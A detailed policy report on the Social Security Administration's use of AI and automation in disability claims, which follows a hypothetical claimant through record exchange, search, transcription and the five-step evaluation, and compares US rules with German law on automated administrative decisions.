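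SSA later extended the naive Bayes project to claims it had dismissed for procedural reasons but would otherwise have approved. This is perhaps the best use of the model. A dismissal leaves no finding on disability to review, so a person who was plainly disabled but missed a deadline could otherwise be overlooked.

The same office also tried clustering, which groups similar cases without predicting who should win. An algorithm sorted pending cases into small batches using data from the Appeals Council's case analysis forms and from hearing offices. Staff could then research a regulation once and apply it to several cases. SSA reads the Administrative Procedure Act as ruling out units that specialise in one type of case, so the same employees handled the same cases in a different order. According to Glaze and colleagues, the project ran for a limited time and appeared to reduce both processing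 time and rework.

Clustering may lead analysts to miss errors, and processing times would not show this. An analyst who has just read six back cases with the same error may look for that error in the seventh and overlook a different one. A colleague who reads the seventh case on its own might spot the mistake, and so might Dunn's lawyer if the case were Dunn's.

### Getting the records

SSA officials explained at the National Academies workshop that a claimant's doctors can send the records SSA requests by automated exchange, through an upload site, by mail or by fax.

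Dunn authorises an automated exchange of her records by signing form SSA-827. SSA then asks healthcare organisations whether they have a patient who matches her details, and those that do can return her records within minutes, according to TechTarget's *How EHR sharing speeds up disability applications for patients*. An SSA program called MEGAHIT receives and analyses the records. More than 300 organisations were taking part by early 2026. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Joins TEFCA Network to Improve Disability Decision Processing* (2026), a letter to people who help claimants, dates the agency's first live exchange to 2009.

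TEFCA, which SSA joined in February 2026, is a federally sponsored agreement that connects separate health record networks. It is growing quickly, with nearly 25,000 organisations on it by November 2026, when the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense joined, according to MeriTalk's *VA, Pentagon Join Nationwide TEFCA Health Data Exchange*. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, says TEFCA makes decisions "typically up to 50% faster". That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much time the average claimant saves.

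*Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* (Robles, 2026) quotes an SSA official as saying that the exchange gives the agency "complete, structured medical records within seconds or minutes". "Structured" means that items such as diagnoses and test results arrive in labelled fields instead of as page images. "Complete" is too strong, since the exchange can return only what the connected organisations hold. If Dunn's hospital is connected but her small-town counsellor is not, her file will quickly fill with evidence about her back but contain little about her depression.

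SSA must still make every reasonable effort to get the counsellor's notes, but an examiner with a long queue may assume a thick file is complete and stop asking for records. Dunn or her representative would be the most likely to notice the missing notes, if they checked the list of evidence. A false match, which puts another patient's records in her file, should be easier to spot because the details will conflict with the rest of the file.

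Structured data also suits some findings better than others. A diagnosis code or a scan result helps at steps two and three of the evaluation. How long Dunn can stand is more likely to appear in a doctor's free-text notes, if it was recorded at all.

Software increasingly helps write those sentences too. SSA sponsored the National Academies workshop to learn how AI tools in clinics change the records it receives. The topics included how SSA could recognise records that AI had created or altered, and what such systems might leave out. Suppose Dunn tells her doctor that she has to lie down every afternoon, and the clinic's note-writing program omits the remark as small talk. The remark would still be missing even if every later step worked perfectly, and only Dunn or her doctor could notice, by reading the note.

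### Removing duplicates and searching the file

When several hospitals, two state examiners and a lawyer have added to a file, it will contain many pages more than once. SSA's Duplicate Identification Process uses image recognition to find the repeated pages. A staff member can then mark them before the hearing, though someone will read a page twice if the program misses a duplicate.

Wrongly marking a page as a duplicate can matter much more. Clinics often copy the last visit's note forward and change a line or two, so two pages can look almost identical even though one records that Dunn can stand for an hour and the other, from six months later, for twenty minutes. If staff set the later page aside as a copy, they also set aside the evidence that she got worse. The judge is unlikely to look through the discarded pages, but her representative might, having gathered many of the records.

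ACT-IAC, a group of government and industry technologists, describes in *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* how the IMAGEN software turns the clinical text in applicants' records into data. Adjudicators can then find particular visits, reports and lab results without paging through the whole file. Scanned paper first has to become text, and SSA told the Washington Examiner in March 2026 that it had converted medical files into searchable form.

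SSA's older inventory describes IMAGEN as more than a search tool, calling it "a foundation for machine-based decisional guidance". Brian Peltier, SSA's chief AI officer, told FedScoop that it was one of the agency's biggest successes. In anonymous comments under a blog post, *Future Of AI At Social Security?* (2026), one commenter calls the tool clumsy, and another thinks that experienced examiners have not taken it up. None of these opinions measures how well IMAGEN works, which would require counting the important pages it misses in files that a careful reader has already gone through.

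### How a search result shapes a finding

Suppose the judge in Dunn's case wants to know how long she can stand. The judge searches Dunn's 1,000-page file for "standing" and gets forty passages. Most are unremarkable, and several record a normal gait. The judge reads all forty, weighs them fairly and finds that Dunn can stand for six hours a day.

A search of the claimant's file for "standing" missed page 612, where her doctor wrote that she must lie down after an hour on her feet, because the word is not on that page. A program that searches by meaning would probably find the page but could make other errors, for instance on a faxed page where the conversion to text lost the word "not". Neither program makes findings about the claim, but the judge's finding would have been different if the search had turned up page 612.

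The order of the passages also matters. If the newest come first, a judge short of time sees Dunn's current condition but may never reach the notes from the month she stopped work, and those notes could determine when her benefits should start. If the program ranks passages by relevance, whoever defined relevance has already done some of the judge's work of weighing the evidence.

Counts can mislead even when every passage is accurate. "Normal gait" might appear 31 times in Dunn's file because her clinic's software copied it forward from a single examination. Duplicate detection would not catch this, because the 31 pages have different dates. A screen that displays "normal gait (31)" next to "must lie down (1)" would make that one examination look like overwhelming evidence.

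Highlighting can also help claimants. A tired judge with two such files in a day misses pages too, and good software will often find a note that the judge would have skipped. SSA can measure whether its tools do better than an unaided reader. A search tool for this work should return too much rather than too little, even if users complain, because spending a few seconds on a false hit matters less than missing a page that could decide the claim.

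A representative who knows the file is the person most likely to notice a missing page. SSA's older inventory lists IMAGEN under the office that oversees the state agencies. Most claimants at those agencies, unlike those at hearings, have no representative to do this.

### Transcribing the hearing

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) Hearing Recording and Transcriptions system (HeaRT) records hearings and transcribes them with generative AI. It handles in-person, phone and video hearings, and replaced bulky recording hardware in each hearing office. SSA's *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025) gave 17 March 2025 as the planned completion date for the national rollout. SSA expected to save about $5 million a year and to use the system for roughly 500,000 people.

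The announcement promises more accurate transcripts but gives no error rate. An average rate would not show whether the transcripts are reliable enough, because small errors can change the meaning of testimony. Missing one short sound can turn "I can't stand for long" into "I can stand for long". A vocational expert's "fifteen thousand jobs" can become "fifty thousand", which bears directly on whether work exists in significant numbers. A generative system may also write a smooth sentence where the speaker mumbled, which gives a reader less reason to check the audio than a visible gap would.

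The judge who held the hearing may remember what Dunn said, but a judge who takes over the case later, the Appeals Council, or a federal court will not have heard her. Her lawyer, who was in the room, is the best safeguard against errors in the transcript, provided the lawyer can also get the recording. If SSA kept only the transcript, nobody could prove an error in it.

### Whether SSA summarises records with AI

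When software finds a passage in a medical file, the judge still reads the doctor's own words, but a summary replaces them. It therefore matters a good deal whether SSA already uses large language models to summarize medical files, and the public evidence on this is inconclusive.

In May 2026, an anonymous commenter under *Future Of AI At Social Security?* wrote that test versions of a tool for summarising medical records were already in use and would spread widely within the year. Another replied that no such tool existed at the hearing level. They could both be right if the trial was at the state agencies. But anyone can post there, so the comments are only a lead to follow up. SSA's June 2026 news release on its technology does not mention a summarising tool, and neither does the description of IMAGEN from the federal fund that is paying to improve it.

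Two commenters mention that SSA has a general-purpose chatbot called the Agency Support Companion. Employees could presumably ask it to summarise text, but that is different from SSA issuing a tool for that purpose. Another commenter reported seeing Claude and ChatGPT used to summarise evidence in a demonstration at a conference of claimants' representatives. If representatives are adopting these tools, judges may read AI summaries in lawyers' briefs before SSA provides its own.

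The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a separate disability system for former service members, has already had trouble of this kind. FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* describes an April report by the VA's inspector general, which found 8,000 automated decisions or letters from the pension and fiduciary service that omitted favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely. A VA official told a congressional hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Both statements can be true, which should worry SSA, because an incomplete summary reads as well as a complete one and an employee who relies on it may have no reason to open the file.

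### What SSA plans to do next

The Social Security Administration's page *Super intelligence at Social Security* now uses the term "super intelligence (SI)" where it would once have used "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people at nearly everything, so a program that spots repeated pages would not qualify. According to the page, the agency has used SI for more than 20 years. Only the vocabulary has changed, and the file names of the documents on the page still refer to artificial intelligence.

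One of those documents is the agency-wide AI strategy that Peltier prepared in September 2025. SSA describes it as an assessment of the agency's progress and what it should work on: value to the agency's business, staff skills, technology and data, and oversight. Grace Dille of the trade publication MeriTalk points out that the strategy did not mention agentic AI, which is software that carries out a chain of steps by itself. An agent might detect that Dunn's counsellor has not replied, send a second request, file the notes when they arrive and alert the examiner. By June 2026, Peltier was saying that SSA was preparing to use more agentic AI.

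The Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), issued on 14 August, asks outsiders for ideas on AI and agentic AI in five areas: choosing projects, hiring, technical architecture, training and governance. It does not mention disability decisions. Replies were limited to six pages and due by 28 September, and the request does not commit SSA to anything. It suggests that SSA wants to move faster but had not yet decided how.

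SSA's list of AI uses has also grown, from 14 entries in the older inventory to 33 for 2025. Nine of the 33 are high-impact, the government's label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Those counts come from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register built on the government's file. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list each high-impact use individually, not as part of a general entry. Some of the growth may reflect fuller reporting instead of new software.

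The clearest plan for disability claims is a small project to improve IMAGEN and SSA's National Case Processing System. The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects, has put $1,980,560 into it. Work began in October 2024, and SSA had committed about $1.5 million of that by the latest update to the fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

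The project would give adjudicators feedback while they work, flag possible problems in the reasons for a decision and supply information about occupations. The last two go beyond preparing evidence, because flagging problems bears on the reasoning and occupational information bears on steps four and five. The fund hopes to save "thousands of work hours annually". A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so even 10,000 hours would make up for five of the roughly 7,000 employees the agency cut in 2025.

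In his *Statement for the Record* to Congress (June 2026), SSA Commissioner Bisignano set a goal of cutting the average wait for a first decision from 180 days to 140 in fiscal 2027. Faster record exchange could plausibly account for part of that reduction, since examiners spend much of that time waiting for hospitals to reply.

SSA has gone further with some other kinds of claims, automating them from application to decision with no people involved. Its software had processed more than 340,000 Medicare claims this way by June 2026, and the agency was extending the method to some retirement claims (Social Security Administration, 2026). Those claims depend largely on a person's age and work record, which SSA usually has on file. Dunn's claim depends on how long she can stand, which isn't recorded in any SSA database.

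## Telling findings fixed by rule from findings that need judgement

SSA can decide a Medicare claim without anyone looking at it because two clerks given the same birth date and work record have to reach the same answer. If they disagree, one has made a mistake, and a third clerk can find it. Deciding how long Carol Dunn can stand takes judgement. After reading her 1,000-page file, one careful examiner could settle on four hours and another on six, and both could defend their answer from the evidence in it.

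A rough test for any finding in a disability claim is to suppose that two competent people have the same evidence and disagree about it. If one of them must have made an error that a third person could point to, a rule fixes the finding, and software can make it or check it. If both answers could be reasonable, the finding needs judgement, and the law deals with the disagreement by naming who decides and asking that person for reasons. A language model will produce either kind of finding, but there is no answer key for checking the ones that need judgement.

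### The argument over discretion

Scholars of public administration approach the same problem through discretion, the freedom a rule leaves to the official who applies it. *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy, 2019) introduced the term "artificial discretion" for AI that augments or automates an official's use of discretion. The paper grades tasks by how much discretion a person needs to do them well.

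According to Glaze and colleagues' summary of this work, researchers expect AI to have the most impact on tasks that need little discretion. That is a reasonable expectation because such tasks recur in nearly the same form and people agree on the answers, so a programmer can write down the rules or a model can learn them from past cases.

Glaze and colleagues reply that SSA used AI in deciding disability appeals, which involves a lot of discretion. They describe a program called Insight that checks draft decisions for about thirty kinds of problem. They also describe how the Appeals Council mapped the five-step evaluation as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision and built the tree into the form its analysts fill in.

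Both sides can be right, because the software helped with a discretion-heavy job by doing the parts that need little discretion. The tree fixes which question follows each answer, but an analyst still has to supply the answers. One of Insight's checks compares an age rule cited in the draft with the claimant's date of birth, which takes no discretion. Glaze and colleagues themselves write that SSA's rigid rules on the content of decisions were essential to Insight's success. On the theorists' side, *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance* treats law as a promising field for AI, because programs can model case law from legal databases.

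SSA's appellate staff also found that nearly all errors in decisions were inadvertent. Adjudicators took shortcuts that skipped part of the required analysis, usually without consequence. This is encouraging, since software is good at noticing skipped steps. But the finding may partly reflect which errors are easy to see, because human reviewers also notice skipped steps and would find it much harder to spot evidence that a judge had considered but weighed badly.

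Both positions depend on AI assisting with decisions without making them. Insight makes no decisions and recommends no particular fix. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion* (Anastasopoulos, 2025) favours a similar "centaur" arrangement, in which AI supports officials without replacing them. But this support can turn into decision-making without any change to the software.

The EU's highest court faced this problem in a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. Schufa produced the score and a bank refused the loan. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, the court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if it largely determines the bank's refusal. They report the objection that the court replaced a clear test, whether a person took part, with one that is hard to prove, how far that person relied on the score. The objection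 is fair, but asking only whether a person took part would be nearly useless at SSA, where a signature on every denial would be enough to pass the test.

### Four things called discretion

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. People say that an official has discretion when the official does any of the following:

- **Reading a vague term.** Does Dunn's back "significantly" limit her ability to work?
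- **Weighing conflicting evidence.** Her doctor wrote that she must lie down after an hour on her feet, while another clinic recorded a normal gait.
- **Predicting.** Will her depression last twelve months?
- **Choosing freely between lawful outcomes.** A city official with one grant and five eligible applicants may be free to pick any of them.

Deciding a disability claim often means interpreting vague terms, weighing conflicting evidence and making predictions, but it involves very little free choice. Under the Social Security Act, a person who meets the conditions is entitled to the benefit. A judge may not refuse Dunn because money is short, or approve her because she deserves a reward for twenty years of warehouse work. The judge's free choices are mostly about procedure, such as whether to call a medical expert.

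This helps the case for automation. If Dunn either is or is not disabled, one can argue that whichever person or program gets it right more often should decide. That argument does not apply where an official may choose freely, because there is no correct answer for a program to find and somebody has to answer to the public for the choice.

How hard it is to know who gets a judgement right more often depends on the type of judgement. SSA can score predictions, because they eventually come true or fail, and it can narrow a vague term by writing a more exact rule. Neither method works for conflicting evidence. SSA cannot find out by waiting whether the doctor or the clinic gave the better description of Dunn two years ago, and a rule that always preferred one of them would sometimes be wrong.

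Judges also behave as if they had more freedom than the law gives them. Glaze and colleagues cite a 1978 study by the law professor Jerry Mashaw and others that found wide disparities between SSA's judges, which appeared to come from subjective factors. The disparities persist. If similar claimants get different decisions depending on the judge, some of those decisions are wrong. Using one program everywhere would remove the disparity, but the program could repeat the same mistake for every claimant with a similar condition, such as a bad back.

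### Mashaw's three models of justice

Mashaw later wrote *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a book about SSA's disability program. In it he described three competing ideas of what makes an agency's decisions acceptable to the people they affect.

Under bureaucratic rationality, a good decision is an accurate one made at a reasonable cost. Officials collect facts and apply rules, and supervisors check their work. Under professional treatment, the claimant is more like a patient, and an expert uses training and personal contact to work out what would help. Under moral judgment, an impartial person hears the claimant out and decides what is fair in the circumstances, as in a courtroom.

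SSA's process has elements of all three of Mashaw's models. The examiner's work fits bureaucratic rationality, the medical consultant brings professional expertise (though usually without meeting the claimant), and the judge's hearing comes closest to moral judgment. Mashaw argued that the models compete, so strengthening one tends to weaken the others. He largely defended bureaucratic rationality as the right model for a program this size.

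An accuracy figure would not settle the argument about software, because the models set different standards for a good decision. If a program decided claims like Dunn's more accurately than examiners and for less money, someone committed to bureaucratic rationality would have no complaint, but someone committed to moral judgment would still object that nobody had listened to her. That objection has considerable force when the finding depends on whether to believe her about pain, but none when the finding is what she earned last March.

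### What German law lets a machine decide

German statute law includes a version of this distinction. Since 2017, section 35a of the general Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves neither *Ermessen* (discretion) nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum* (room for judgement), according to the text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*.

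*Ermessen* is an authority's discretion to choose freely what to do once the conditions are met. A *Beurteilungsspielraum*, or margin of assessment, is narrower. It exists where an authority applies a vague term and the courts review the result only in part. German courts fully review how authorities apply most vague terms, so most of these terms leave no margin.

The text of section 35a does not rule out automation for every vague legal term. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of "prevailing public interest", which courts can review but which they think is beyond the capabilities of algorithms. Some scholars would read section 35a as ruling out automation for such terms too. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer would welcome that reading, but they concede that the law's drafting history does not support it.

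Social benefits come under a separate code with a different test. Section 31a of Social Code Book X, as printed in Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X*, allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts reported by the person that the automatic procedure would not identify.

Section 31a would suit disability claims better because its test depends on the person, while section 35a's depends on the type of decision. Disability decisions involve so little free choice that section 35a might allow much of the work to be automated. An American court's deference to a judge's findings of fact might count as a margin of assessment, in which case section 35a would block most hearing decisions, but the categories do not translate neatly. Under section 31a, either the two conflicting accounts of Dunn's walking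 or the statement in her file that she lies down every afternoon would be a reason to involve an official.

But somebody has to notice the reason a claim needs individual handling. If the same program decides the claim and decides whether it needs a person, a case the program misunderstands may never reach one. Under German tax law, which uses a similar test, a return can leave automatic processing in three ways: risk software picks out unusual returns, officials check others at random, and taxpayers can ask for individual handling in a special section of the return. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that the social code does not specify how a claimant should ask for individual handling.

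Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, says Germany regards tax and social law as especially suited to automation. But Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found few fully automated decisions under the general act, among them broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations. The small number reflects caution more than technical limits, since they also blame restrictive law and public distrust. Bavaria's 2022 digital act drops the ban on fully automating discretionary decisions, but requires regular checks of the algorithms and a person whom people can contact for advice or a hearing.

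### Step one: what counts as work

The first of SSA's five steps looks like pure arithmetic. A claimant who earns more than the monthly threshold is generally doing substantial gainful activity, and the claim fails. The threshold rises from $1,690 in 2026 to $1,770 in 2027, according to El Cronista's *Social Security disability recipients will be able to earn more money*. For blind people it rises to $2,950, but only for SSDI, not SSI. A program can apply these rules, even to a job that runs across the new year, where countable earnings of $1,720 a month would be over the threshold in December 2026 but under it in January 2027.

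The judgement lies in what counts. Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* explains that SSA compares the threshold with earnings net of impairment-related work expenses, and that a person above it is only "ordinarily" doing substantial gainful activity. SSA also leaves out any part of the wage that the claimant's work did not earn, which it calls a subsidy:

countable earnings = gross pay − subsidy − impairment-related work expenses

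Suppose Dunn takes a job in 2026 at her cousin's shop for $1,900 a month. She pays $90 a month for medicine that keeps her back pain under control. Deducting that leaves $1,810, which is still over the limit for step one. But her cousin lets her lie down in the afternoons and says she does about three-quarters of another assistant's work. If SSA accepts that, a quarter of her pay, $475, is a subsidy. Her countable earnings are then $1,335, and she passes step one.

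The three-quarters figure is not in payroll data. Someone has to ask the cousin, decide whether a relative's estimate is credible, and perhaps compare her duties with a colleague's. If she had a real break from work before the job, and it lasts six months or less and ends because of her back, SSA may disregard it as an unsuccessful work attempt. Someone has to weigh the evidence to decide whether she stopped because of her back or because the shop was losing money. Self-employment is even harder to judge, because the owner of a failing business can work full time and earn nothing.

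Most applicants raise none of these problems. When an applicant reports no work and the wage records agree, a program could pass the claim to step two with little risk. It should not deny a claim just because a wage exceeds the threshold. A form modelled on the German tax return could ask about special treatment at work, which would catch some exceptions, and an employee could look at the rest.

Errors here should be fairly easy to find. Dunn knows what she earned and how her cousin treated her, so if SSA wrote that it had denied her claim because of her wages, she would have something specific to dispute. SSA could also call the employers in a random sample of such denials and count how often it had missed a subsidy.

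### Step two: whether an impairment is severe

At step two, proving that an impairment exists takes less judgement than deciding whether it is "severe". For the first, software can look for a clinical sign or laboratory finding and check whether the person who recorded it belongs to a profession that SSA accepts.

Under SSA's regulations, an impairment is not severe if it does not significantly limit the ability to do basic work activities, such as standing, lifting, following simple instructions and getting on with a supervisor. A 1985 ruling defines a non-severe impairment as a slight abnormality with no more than a minimal effect on the ability to work. This makes clear that the bar for severity is low, but "slight" and "minimal" are also vague.

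For depression, the decision maker also rates Dunn's limitations in four areas of mental functioning, including concentration and dealing with other people, on SSA's scale of none, mild, moderate, marked or extreme. If every rating is none or mild, SSA will generally find the depression not severe. A program can apply that rule perfectly. It is harder to decide whether a woman who loses track of television programmes but manages her own bills has a mild or a moderate problem with concentration.

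A model could learn to imitate examiners' ratings, but examiners may not agree with one another. Glaze and colleagues advise agencies to measure how consistently staff understand a task before paying for AI to support it. To measure this for severity ratings, SSA could give the same fifty closed files to thirty examiners who work separately. If they disagreed about a file, a model trained on their past decisions would learn which view was more common, and its accuracy score would mostly measure how often it matched the majority.

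The twelve-month requirement calls for a prediction. If Dunn has been depressed for seven months when the examiner reads her file, the examiner has to decide whether the depression will last another five. Software might do this well, since it can compare her with thousands of earlier patients, while a psychologist remembers a few hundred. SSA can also test the software's predictions against later records, because the twelve months have usually passed by the time of a hearing. But SSA stops collecting records on people who give up after a denial, so a model tested only on those who appealed might look better or worse than it is.

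SSA must also consider impairments in combination. A program that scored Dunn's back, her depression and her poor sleep separately could rate each one slight and deny the claim, even though together they would keep her from any full-time job. A rise in step-two denials among people with several minor conditions would be a warning sign of this error.

If a program wrongly classifies an impairment as severe at step two, the claim moves to step three, which takes SSA more time but doesn't cause any claimant to lose a benefit. If it wrongly classifies every impairment in the file as not severe, the claim ends in a denial. SSA could therefore let software advance claims past step two but allow only a person to deny one there.

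### Step three: one listing, criterion by criterion

The listings come closest to a checklist. Dunn's back problem falls under listing 1.15, which covers disorders of the skeletal spine that compromise a nerve root, as Nolo's *Disability Benefits for Nerve Root Compression* explains. The listing has four parts, and she must satisfy all of them.

| Part of listing 1.15 | What software could find | What someone still has to judge |
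|---|---|---|
| A. Pain, tingling or muscle fatigue along the path of the nerve | Every complaint of leg pain, with its date | Whether "left leg hurts" describes that path |
| B. Muscle weakness, signs of nerve irritation, and either reduced sensation or weak reflexes | Results of each physical examination | Which examination to believe if two conflict |
| C. Imaging consistent with a compromised nerve root | The radiologist's report | Whether a disc "touching" the nerve is enough |
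| D. Physical limits that last twelve months, and a documented medical need for a walker, two canes or a similar device, or a comparable loss of use of the arms | Mentions of devices and arm problems | Whether she needs the device, and for how long |

Suppose Dunn has pain down her left leg, a weak foot, a poor ankle reflex, a positive leg-raising test and a scan that shows a disc pressing on the nerve. These findings satisfy A, B and C. She fails D because her arms are fine and she uses only one cane, on bad days.

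A program could reach that result in seconds. If no page in a complete file mentions a walker, a wheelchair, a second cane or trouble with her arms, she cannot meet the listing, however the evidence is judged. The search has to be broad because SSA does not require a prescription for the device. A program that looked only for prescriptions would miss a physiotherapist's note about why she needs a walker.

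Finding that someone does meet the listing is harder, because errors accumulate. Listing 1.15 requires about seven separate findings: one in part A, three in part B, one in part C and two in part D. If a program gets each one right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all seven right is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

It would miss three in ten of the people who qualify. Real errors tend to cluster in badly scanned files, so the share it finds would probably be higher than 70%, but still well below 95%. A miss at this step does not end the claim, but it delays the decision and could lose the claimant the case.

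Even the text of a listing can be open to dispute. Until 2021 SSA judged back conditions like Dunn's under an older listing, *Listing 1.04 Disorders of the Spine* (2016), whose criteria were pain along the nerve, limited movement of the spine, muscle weakness with loss of sensation or reflexes and, for the lower back, a positive leg-raising test both sitting and lying down. SSA read the listing as requiring all of these at the same examination. In *Radford v. Colvin* (2013) a federal appeals court disagreed, and SSA's *Acquiescence Ruling 15-1(4)* (2015) applied the court's reading within that court's territory (Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas). For more than five years, the same file could meet the listing in Virginia and fail it in Ohio. A program would have had to take account of where the claimant lived, and it could not have learned to do so from medical data.

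SSA ended the dispute in April 2021, when *Revised Medical Criteria for Evaluating Musculoskeletal Disorders* replaced the old listing. The new criteria had to appear in the records within a period of four consecutive months, which SSA later extended temporarily to twelve because the pandemic had disrupted medical appointments. A computer can check this, as long as someone keeps the number of months up to date. But a claimant whose scan came a few weeks too late fails the listing, however ill she is.

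### Medical equivalence

SSA's regulations allow a finding of medical equivalence in three situations. In the first, the claimant has a listed condition and lacks one of the required findings, but has other findings of equal medical significance. In the second, the claimant's condition is not listed but closely resembles one that is. In the third, the claimant has several impairments that do not meet a listing individually but together are as serious as one that does.

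Dunn might argue that her back condition and depression together equal listing 1.15. Someone would then have to judge whether her depression makes up for the lack of a walker, and SSA publishes no rule for weighing one against the other. Software could identify the closest listing, show which finding is missing and gather evidence that might replace it. That would be useful because a busy judge may not consider equivalence unless the representative raises it.

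A program's opinion could not support an approval. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 17-2p* (2017) sets out the evidence that judges need to find that a claimant equals a listing. According to the passage quoted in Greeman Toomey's *Social Security Issues New Rule On Medical Equivalence*, the judge is responsible for this finding and must base it on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. The record must also contain one of three things, all of which come from people: an earlier finding by a state agency's medical or psychological consultant, evidence from a medical expert at the hearing level, or a report from the Appeals Council's medical support staff. German scholars reach a similar result by ruling out full automation for decisions that require another body's opinion.

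The ruling requires much less of a judge who finds no equivalence. According to *Regulation Summaries* from LSNC, a legal aid organisation in northern California, the judge need not obtain expert evidence if the record does not reasonably support equivalence. Nor does the judge need to cite specific evidence for the finding, because a statement that the impairment does not equal a listing is enough.

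This is risky when judges use drafting software, because a template or a language model can put that sentence into every unfavourable decision, and it will satisfy the ruling whether or not the judge considered equivalence. If the judge did not, the finding was automated, even though equivalence is one of the least mechanical questions in the evaluation. The finished decision would not show that this had happened. SSA could check for the problem by giving medical experts a random sample of these files, without telling them the outcome, and asking whether any of the claimants equalled a listing. It could also watch for a fall in equivalence findings after a new drafting tool is introduced.

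## Assessing what the claimant can still do

Carol Dunn's back condition does not meet a listing. Suppose that no medical expert thinks it equals one either. Her claim then depends on her RFC, the most she can still do in a full-time job. This is the hardest finding in a disability claim to automate, because it describes how Dunn would cope in a job she does not have, and no one will observe her in one. The judge has to infer it from the opinions of doctors who disagree, what she says about her pain, and notes that clinics wrote for other purposes.

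### One ability at a time

*SSR 96-8p* (1996), the Social Security Administration's main ruling on this assessment, sets the standard as working eight hours a day, five days a week. The judge must consider seven kinds of physical effort separately: sitting, standing, walking, lifting, carrying, pushing and pulling. The judge also considers abilities that do not depend on strength, such as stooping, handling objects, hearing, following instructions and responding to a supervisor. The judge may sum up the result with a label such as "sedentary" or "light" work only after considering these abilities.

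The order matters because a judge who started from the label "light" might miss a specific limit, such as how long Dunn can sit. Light work usually requires about six hours a day on one's feet, and sedentary work requires about six hours in a chair. A difference of a couple of hours could decide her claim, because a 54-year-old warehouse worker who can do only sedentary work will often win, and one who can do light work usually will not.

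Dunn's file and her hearing might give the judge this to work with:

| Ability | Dunn's testimony | Dr Hale, who treats her | Dr Orr, who examined her once for SSA | Elsewhere in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 30 minutes, then she has to lie down | 4 hours a day, 30 minutes at a time | 6 hours a day | Counsellor's note that she travelled two hours to a funeral |
| Standing | Less than an hour | 2 hours a day; must lie down after an hour | 6 hours a day | "Normal gait" in 31 notes, copied from one examination |
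| Lifting | A bag of groceries | 10 pounds | 20 pounds | Nothing |
| Concentration | Loses track of television programmes | No opinion | No opinion | Counsellor: distracted and tearful, but pays her own bills |

A language model could draft this table in minutes, with a page number beside each entry, and a judge with two such files to get through in a day would welcome it. But the table doesn't include what Dunn can actually do, which the judge still has to decide.

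Blank spaces in such a table need care because, under the ruling, the judge must treat an ability as unlimited if nobody alleges a limit on it and nothing in the file suggests one. Suppose a physiotherapist wrote that Dunn's weak foot gives way on stairs, and the program missed the note. If Dunn doesn't mention the problem either, the judge has to find that she can climb stairs without limit. A missed page therefore counts against the claimant, and the decision won't show that anything was missed.

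The ruling also bars the judge from counting age or natural build when assessing the RFC. Age matters a great deal later, at step five. Age would be hard to keep out of the RFC assessments of a model trained on past decisions, because older claimants win more often for reasons unrelated to what they can still do. Deleting the birth date would not help much if the file mentions grandchildren and thirty years of work, which also suggest the claimant's age. SSA could test for this by altering only the age in a set of closed files and checking whether the model's RFC assessments change.

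### The same back, different limits

People with the same diagnosis can have different RFCs. Policy text from the Social Security Administration (2000) gives the example of two people with the same low back disorder, one of whom may be fully capable of medium work, while the other, because of pain, can do no more than light work. Software could compare Dunn's scan with thousands of others and report how people with similar scans get on, but that may not match what Dunn can do.

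Suppose 70 of every 100 people whose scans look like Dunn's can sit for six hours a day. A program that answered "six hours" for all of them would be right 70 percent of the time, but it would be wrong about all 30 who cannot, the group Dunn says she belongs to.

A better program would use the claimant's testimony and her doctors' notes as well as the scan. But SSA has no set of correct answers for checking how the program weighs that evidence. Later earnings offer a partial check on past findings, since someone who is denied benefits and then holds a desk job for two years could evidently sit. They are less useful when someone never works again, because that person may have been unable to work or may have found that nobody would hire them.

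### Two doctors who disagree

For decades SSA gave special weight to the opinion of a claimant's own doctor. The 1996 ruling still contains a passage requiring "controlling weight" for a treating doctor's opinion if it is well supported and does not conflict with other substantial evidence. SSA replaced that rule for claims filed on or after 27 March 2017, as the Eighth Circuit recounts in *Cropper v. Dudek*. A language model could easily miss the change, because many older rulings and court opinions describe the old rule as settled law. A model that relied on them would favour Dr Hale's opinion for the wrong reason.

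Under the current rule, no medical opinion gets automatic deference (for SSI, see the Social Security Administration's *How we consider and articulate medical opinions and prior administrative medical findings*). The judge decides how persuasive each opinion is, based mainly on supportability, which is how well the doctor backs it up with objective evidence and explanation, and consistency, which is how well it fits the evidence from everyone else. The judge must explain how both factors apply to each doctor's opinion.

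Other factors count too, including how long and how often the doctor has seen the claimant, the doctor's specialty, and whether later evidence has undermined the opinion. The judge does not normally have to discuss these factors unless two differing opinions are equally well supported and equally consistent. In *Woods v. Kijakazi* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the old hierarchy of doctors no longer applies but the treatment relationship is still relevant.

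Dr Hale has seen Dunn fourteen times in two years. He gave his opinion on a form with ticked boxes and one line of explanation: "disc disease, see chart". Dr Orr saw her once, for 25 minutes, and wrote three careful pages with measurements. But Dr Orr examined Dunn before her foot became weak.

A language model can count the visits, match Dr Hale's ticked boxes to the examinations in his chart, and show that Dr Orr never saw the evidence of weakness. When the judge considers consistency, the model can also show that the 31 notes of a normal gait come from one examination.

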